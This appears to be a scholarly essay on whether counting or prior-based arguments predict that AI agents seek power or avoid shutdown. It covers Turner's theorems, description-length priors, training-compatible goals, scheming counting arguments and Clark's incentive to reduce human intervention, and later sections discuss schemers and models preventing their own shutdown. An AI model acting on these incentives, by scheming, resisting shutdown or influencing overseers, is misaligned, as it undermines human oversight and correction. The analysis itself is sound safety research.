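Jaynes also championed a generalization of the principle of indifference. His rule is to choose, from the probability distributions that fit what we know, the one with the highest entropy, which is the least informative. Turner and colleagues use this rule to describe their standard example. If we know only that each reward lies between 0 and 1, the rule gives independent uniform draws. If we know only the mean and variance of each reward, and they are the same for every outcome, it gives independent draws from one normal distribution, much like the distribution Gallow uses for some of his results.

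Both of these priors are exchangeable, but only because our initial information was symmetric. If we know that u(Off) lies between 0 and 2 while the other two values lie between 0 and 1, the rule selects the distribution under which Off is best with probability 2/3. If the constraints are symmetric but our list contains ten variants of Off alongside the other two outcomes, the probability that one of the variants is best is 5/6. Maximum entropy derives a prior from a list of outcomes and a set of constraints, so it can't settle a disagreement about what belongs on the list.

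### Description length

A prior based on description length, which has some appeal as a model of goals, gives more weight to utility functions that a short computer program can specify. In an environment with a million end states, naming an arbitrary one takes about 20 bits, so a function that rewards only that state needs a fairly long description. A state with a convenient name might take only 5 bits. If a description of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the function that rewards the conveniently named state would get about 33,000 times as much weight. The prior is therefore far from exchangeable, and whether it favours shutdown depends on which goals are easy to describe.

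Description length depends on the choice of universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Changing the machine changes all description lengths by at most a constant, because one can put a translation program in front of any program. This result, an invariance theorem, is reassuring for someone who wants to predict a long sequence of data, because the constant limits how many additional errors the change of machine can cause.

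Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that there is no such reassurance for an agent that has to act. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Take any computable policy π and any small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior, and let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once it departs from π. Leike and Hutter then define a new prior:

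ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no experience can reduce its belief in ν. If it departs from π, it expects a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice as long as the expected reward from π exceeds ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior, but it is still universal, since it gives positive weight to every computable environment.

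Stronger results hold if the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps. Every policy is then the only optimal one under some universal prior, and there is also a universal prior under which all policies are optimal. The first result closely resembles Shah's construction, and the second closely resembles the reward function that is zero everywhere, except that here the prior over environments is chosen to get the result, rather than the utility function.

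Leike and Hutter vary an agent's beliefs about its environment, but their method of mixing priors works equally well for an observer's beliefs about an agent's goals. Suppose a universal machine M gives a probability of 1/3 to utility functions that make Off best. A second machine reads one extra bit at the start of each program. If the bit is 0, it outputs the function that assigns 1 to Off and 0 to everything else. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program on M. Each function's shortest description grows by at most one bit, but the probability that Off is best rises from 1/3 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

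One could try to exclude such machines as unnatural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short translation programs, but this only moves the choice to the reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the stable set of weights he sought does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead proposes a prior over all the machines. As long as it includes every universal machine, this yields the same class of priors as using single machines, so someone still has to choose the weights.

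Defenders of description length reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice is a problem only for short sequences of data, and the problem can be reduced by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data. This is a good answer for weather forecasting, but there is much less relevant data for forecasting the goals of a kind of agent that nobody has built, so those forecasts depend more on the machine. Background knowledge about how people specify goals would help, but it would then account for much of the prior.

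### Utility functions built from features

Turner has since suggested a more realistic restriction. Nobody assigns independent rewards to a trillion states. Developers reward an agent for things they can observe, such as eating dots or scoring touchdowns, and most rearrangements of such a reward function are too irregular for anyone to specify. He therefore considers reward functions of the form

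R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + α_d f_d(s),

where each f measures a feature of the state s and each α is a coefficient. The measure now applies to the coefficients, and the relabelling argument exchanges features instead of states.

The choice of measure can make the tendency towards more options stronger or weaker. In one example, going left gives access to a triangle and a plain square, and going right gives access to a circle, a star and a plain square. If rewards can differ between any two states, Turner's theorems guarantee only that at least half of each orbit favours going right or is indifferent. If the reward depends only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because one of the three shapes is on the left and two are on the right. But if the only features are "alive" and "dead", survival and death are equally likely to be favoured, even in an environment where counting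 states would favour survival by a thousand to one.

Sometimes exchanging features yields no guarantee. Suppose the features are an agent's two coordinates. On the left it can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and on the right (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both coefficients are −1, going left is best, and it stays best when the coefficients are exchanged because they are equal. Which side most utility functions favour therefore depends on whether positive or negative coefficients are more likely, and exchanging features cannot determine that.

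Turner applies this to the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If any coefficient is positive, he expects a competent training process to produce an agent that gathers that resource and stays in the game. If all are negative, the agent gets rid of its resources and is then indifferent to losing. If there are three resources and a fair coin toss sets the sign of each coefficient, the agent would gather resources in seven cases out of eight. A reader objected that an agent with a large stock to get rid of might first cripple its opponent so it could spend the resources safely. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, though not in the standard one.

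His general condition is that the orbit argument still holds when only plausible functions are considered if, for every plausible function that favours the smaller set of options, the rearranged versions that favour the larger set are also plausible. This is much easier to check than a prior over all functions, and it makes the assumption explicit, but it still weights all plausible rearrangements equally. Turner later also warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the agent it trains, so these shares describe the reward functions developers might write, which may differ from the goals their systems pursue.

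### "Almost all" and "most"

In mathematics, a claim holds for "almost all" utility functions if the exceptions form a null set, meaning a set with probability zero. Such claims depend far less on the measure, because the same ones hold under any two priors with the same null sets, however differently those priors distribute the remaining weight. The reweighting in the full-support proof can lower a probability from 0.999999 to 0.01, but it can't change a probability of 1, because it multiplies weights by positive numbers and so never creates or removes a null set.

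Some claims about power hold under a wide range of measures. Tarsney's results about interiority hold under every prior that gives probability zero to valuing all outcomes equally, so they need no symmetry assumption. Bostrom's claim about "almost any final goal" would also avoid disputes about which measure to use if its exceptions had probability zero under all of these priors.

For the fork, the utility functions that make Off best form an open region, so every prior with full support gives them positive probability. The claim "almost all utility functions make staying on best" is therefore false under all such priors. The million-to-one estimate for Pac-Man also falls short of "almost all", because the exceptions still have positive probability.

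Even priors with full support can have different null sets. An observer might draw the utility of each outcome independently from a normal distribution, but add a 10 per cent chance that A and B have exactly the same value. This mixture still gives positive probability to every open region, but "almost all utility functions distinguish A from B" is true under the independent draws and false under the mixture. Exact ties are common, since an agent has one whenever it does not care about the difference between two outcomes.

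## Whether most possible goals tell us about the goals of trained systems

At the junction with three exits, avoiding shutdown is the best long-run choice for about 76 per cent of reward functions if rewards are independent and uniform. An engineer about to start a trained system wants to know the probability that this particular system will avoid shutdown. The two numbers match only if training produces goals as evenly as the calculation assumes and the system then pursues the goal it was given.

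Turner and colleagues suggest treating their distribution over reward functions as our prior beliefs about an agent, but they leave it to future work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, name two obstacles to this. An agent may not learn to optimize the reward function its developers used. Training also shapes an agent's goals to reflect what people want, so those goals are not a random sample of all possible goals.

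### What reward does during training

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and a reward function scores the results. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Turner has since stressed that reward mainly controls how strongly each attempt changes the network. This procedure does not guarantee that the trained network aims at reward, or even represents it.

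Turner now thinks he made a serious mistake in his first paper on power-seeking by treating the reward function as what an agent pursues, and he has added disclaimers to it. He thinks his paper with Tadepalli makes this mistake to a lesser degree and has some chance of applying to real training, because it also covers learned policies. He still considers its results informative about agents that choose actions based on what those actions will produce, such as the number of diamonds. But in 2024 he described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems.

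He acknowledges one argument for expecting systems to care about reward. Human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often come to care about something close to what their brains reward. He still worries about people who build agents out of language models and give them large projects. Those people supply the goal, so the relevant prior is over the instructions people give.

### Thorstad's objection to permutations

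Thorstad argues that even if an agent maximizes a value function, facts about permutations of that function are "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent that is at the junction and assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 each to W₁ and W₂, 1 each to E₁ and E₂, and 0 to the junction and the two connecting states. This agent prefers to shut down. A patient agent would go east if we swapped the values of shutdown and E₂, and west if we instead swapped those of shutdown and W₁.

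These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, or about 19 per cent. Thorstad argues that the agent acts on the values it has, and that the other 1,679 arrangements have no influence on it.

Thorstad then considers how the count might still matter. Perhaps the agent is lucky to favour shutdown, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. If so, we should expect many of the agents we train to avoid shutdown. He replies that Turner and colleagues' model does not include training or the learning of values, so it can't show which arrangements could easily have come about.

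He makes the same reply about preferring to help the old lady rather than rob her. He thinks he could not easily have had the opposite preference, even with different parents, genes and upbringing. He likewise expects that a superintelligent agent could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training and its ability to learn morality were imperfect.

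This defeats the inference from counting alone. The count of 321 out of 1,680 would be the same whether developers had trained a system a million times to accept shutdown or the system had never encountered the choice. But it does not defeat an argument that includes a model of training, because such an argument is meant to show which arrangements could easily have come about. Thorstad's own view that harmful arrangements could not easily have come about is also an empirical claim about training.

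Some of his evidence for that claim comes from language models. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the difference between the instruction and what people want, but weaker evidence about what the model would do, because a system with other goals might give the same answer.

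Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored chests in environments with plenty of keys. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on more varied data, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

He also questions how far an agent would go to get power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A utility function can include these concerns. Randomly rearranging the values it assigns to outcomes would usually destroy the pattern that makes robbery unattractive, so counting rearrangements gives little weight to agents like him.

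### Goals that fit the training

Turner and Tadepalli only speculated that advanced training methods would be retargetable. Krakovna and Kramar try to supply part of the missing model of training. They divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. They assume the agent learns a goal from this set, but not necessarily the reward function its developers used.

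Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the set includes reward functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. Shutdown leads to a terminal state that gives its reward once. The other actions lead to unvisited states, some of them recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. The agent can no longer reach any state from training, and all rewards are zero or positive.

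The proof swaps the reward of the terminal state with that of a recurrent one. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can move straight to a recurrent state and stay there. The discounted number of visits to that state is 10, so shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of the recurrent state. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward and the agent receives it repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

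Both states are new to the agent, so the swap does not change any reward it received in training. Krakovna and Kramar therefore conclude that the new function is also in the training-compatible set. This step seems to require that no untried action in training could have led to the new states. Otherwise, moving a large reward to one of them could make the trained agent's choices suboptimal in training too.

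If n recurrent states satisfy the condition on the discount rate, there are n such swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least 75 per cent with three such states and at least 99 per cent with 99. As the discount rate approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state eventually satisfies the condition.

How often shutdown is best depends heavily on the assumption that it gives its reward only once. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a single recurrent state, with both rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, shutdown is best only 5 per cent of the time, but it would be best half the time if its reward also lasted forever. The assumption that rewards are never negative matters too. If they range from −1 to 1, shutdown is again best half the time, because an agent that expects only negative rewards has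 a reason to stop.

Krakovna and Kramar reintroduce a measure over goals by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Taken literally, this requires a limit on the size of rewards, because doubling every reward in a compatible function gives another compatible function, and there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded set. Their proof needs only the weaker assumption that swapping rewards among unvisited states never changes a goal's probability. Tarsney assumes the same kind of symmetry for final outcomes, but here it applies only to states that training did not reach.

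Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that the new situation is completely separate from training. They would like future work to relax these assumptions and study how likely they are to hold.

Their argument partly answers Thorstad, because it explains how an agent could behave perfectly in training and still have goals that lead it to avoid shutdown. But his example of the old lady suggests a reply. Someone who learns not to rob people will usually avoid blackmailing them too, even if nobody taught him about blackmail. If trained systems extend what they learn to new situations in a similar way, the rewards of unvisited states depend on those of visited ones, and swapping the unvisited states' rewards does change a goal's probability.

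### Networks that could have failed to generalize

A dispute about scheming also concerns how trained systems extend what they learn. An AI system schemes if it behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined a counting argument for expecting this. The argument's premises are that a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, and that a system that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Its conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

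Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks cannot learn. Many more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that fails on new data.

Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 examples. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions give the right answer on all of those examples. One picked at random would get about 1 in 19,999 of the remaining problems right. Yet real networks do generalize to new addition problems.

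Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which networks were able to represent the bad functions, but ordinary training did not find them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data while keeping almost perfect accuracy on the training data. In a task where guessing gives 50 per cent, these networks scored below 53 per cent on new data, while a network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5 per cent. The bad networks often had weights close to those of the good one.

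CoinRun is a smaller test of the same kind. In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a reader pointed out that randomizing the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. Even then, very many reward functions fit the training episodes but disagree with coin-seeking elsewhere. If training drew uniformly from all the reward functions that fit, we would not expect the agent to seek coins reliably in new levels. The result therefore counts against Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumption, at least for small agents in a video game.

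Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have underlying goals to count. In their view, a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a goal is an observer's summary of those habits. They compare this with an old puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. As long as the dots are usually flies, both kinds of frog behave the same way and get fed, so natural selection need not determine which target the frog is "really" aiming at.

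They argue that training likewise only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to encounter. That is some reassurance about situations similar to those in training, but Krakovna and Kramar are concerned with a completely new situation.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The failure of one counting argument does not justify so low a figure on its own, but they also appeal to features of neural networks, such as a tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They think this tendency makes a sudden switch from good to bad behaviour unlikely.

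### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope's parody counts the wrong things. He argued that one should count the ways of implementing a function, and that a simple function can be implemented in many more ways than a complicated one.

Suppose every program is exactly 20 bits long. A rule that fits all the data with a straight line takes 8 bits, and the other 12 bits have no effect, so 4,096 programs implement the same line. Memorizing the training data takes 15 bits, and the remaining 5 determine the answers to new questions, so 32 programs memorize the data, each implementing a different function. The memorizing functions outnumber the line 32 to 1, but the programs that implement the line outnumber those that memorize 4,096 to 32, or 128 to 1. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalize.

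Turner agrees that counting settings of a network's weights makes more sense than counting functions, and mentions some evidence that a function's share of those settings approximates how often training finds it. But Hubinger himself says we don't understand the space of weights well enough to do the count. Turner concludes that nobody has yet produced a working counting argument for scheming.

Byrnes replied instead that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that adds "helpfulness". If random leftover bits then fill the blank, the goal could be almost anything. Training would not rule out these goals if the system already understood its situation, because a schemer with any of them would give the right answers so that it could pursue its goal later. Byrnes accepts that the argument provides negligible evidence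 about systems that couldn't scheme, which he thinks includes the agents in CoinRun. So the CoinRun result is little evidence about the systems he has in mind.

A critic in the same discussion asked what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. Nearly every possible value for a coin's bias is wrong, but if the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. We can find the right answer among many wrong ones if the evidence makes most of the wrong ones very improbable.

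Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that he recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, Carlsmith does not think we should become confident that he avoids Chinese restaurants. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize doesn't show that training avoids schemers, unless we can identify a tendency that explains both. He agrees that direct evidence about which systems training favours could quickly outweigh the count.

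*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies Bertrand's paradox to this dispute. The share of possible goals that are friendly to humans, like the probability that a random chord of a circle is long, depends on how we describe the possibilities. A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share under almost any description that doesn't already include information about human values. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments.

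The author then gives an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. We don't know whether a training process that makes systems safe for humans is as easy to find. The author grants that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train systems.

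### An argument without a distribution over goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid the problem by deriving an incentive that does not depend on any distribution over goals. An agent has a goal that takes time to achieve, and humans can stop it or change its goal along the way. Let X* be the agent's expected success if humans never intervened, v the probability that they intervene, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent's expected success is then

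X* − vL.

If X* is 10, v is 0.1 and L is 5, expected success is 9.5. Reducing v to 0.05 raises it to 9.75. Whatever the goal is, an agent that expects to lose from human intervention does better if intervention becomes less likely. Clark admits that this claim is nearly true by definition once he has stated its conditions.

The argument relies on conditions on the agent instead of a distribution over goals. The agent must maximize expected utility, so the argument does not apply to agents whose preferences are deliberately incomplete, as in a design by Thornley. Its goal must require it to keep operating, and must not itself be human existence and welfare. The agent must also be "settled", meaning that it sees no value in human correction. If it instead expects overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make, L can be negative. With L = −2 in the example, expected success is 10.2 and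 falls if intervention becomes less likely.

An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but Clark argues that it may still have reason to influence the few people who can override it. Its incentive depends on whether it counts people's control over their own affairs as part of their welfare, and on how it weighs a loss to a few overseers against benefits to everyone else.

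We still need a probability to predict what trained systems will do. We have to ask how often training produces agents that see no value in correction, rather than how many goals favour avoiding shutdown. Clark says that it is disputed how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether systems regard their own competence as settled.

Even a settled agent might lose more than it gains by reducing human control. Clark accepts that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size. Tarsney expects better predictions where an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, because the gain is then more likely to outweigh the losses.

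### What measurements on trained models sample

Researchers can also study the preferences of trained systems directly. For example, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 23 language models and found that these utilities correlated positively with an AI's non-coercive power and, in more capable models, negatively with its coercive power.

If the models' utilities came from a prior that treated all 500 outcomes alike, both correlations would average zero. The negative correlation with coercive power suggests that training gives such outcomes lower values than that prior would, as Thorstad would expect. The positive correlation with non-coercive power is harder to interpret, because the models may have learned to value such outcomes from their training data, or they may value power as a means to other things. In either case, a model might act differently if it could actually gain power.

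These measurements sample models and prompts. Developers train language models by similar methods on overlapping collections of text, so the 23 models are not independent draws from a space of utility functions. A correlation across them is evidence about other models built the same way, but may not hold for systems trained differently.

A direct test of shutdown avoidance would have the same limits. Suppose a model prevents its own shutdown in 30 of 100 runs. This rate is an estimate of how often that model prevents shutdown with those instructions in that environment, and different instructions could produce a different rate. It doesn't mean that 30 per cent of possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or that the model has such a goal 30 per cent of the time. The model might have misunderstood the instruction, or continued its task out of habit.

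A low rate of shutdown avoidance would count against the prior that someone had used to turn Turner's theorems into a prediction. It would not refute the theorems themselves, which are mathematical results about what is optimal for different reward functions. To find out what was wrong with the prior, researchers would have to vary the training as well as the prompts, for example by training otherwise identical models on different rewards and then offering each the same chance to avoid shutdown.
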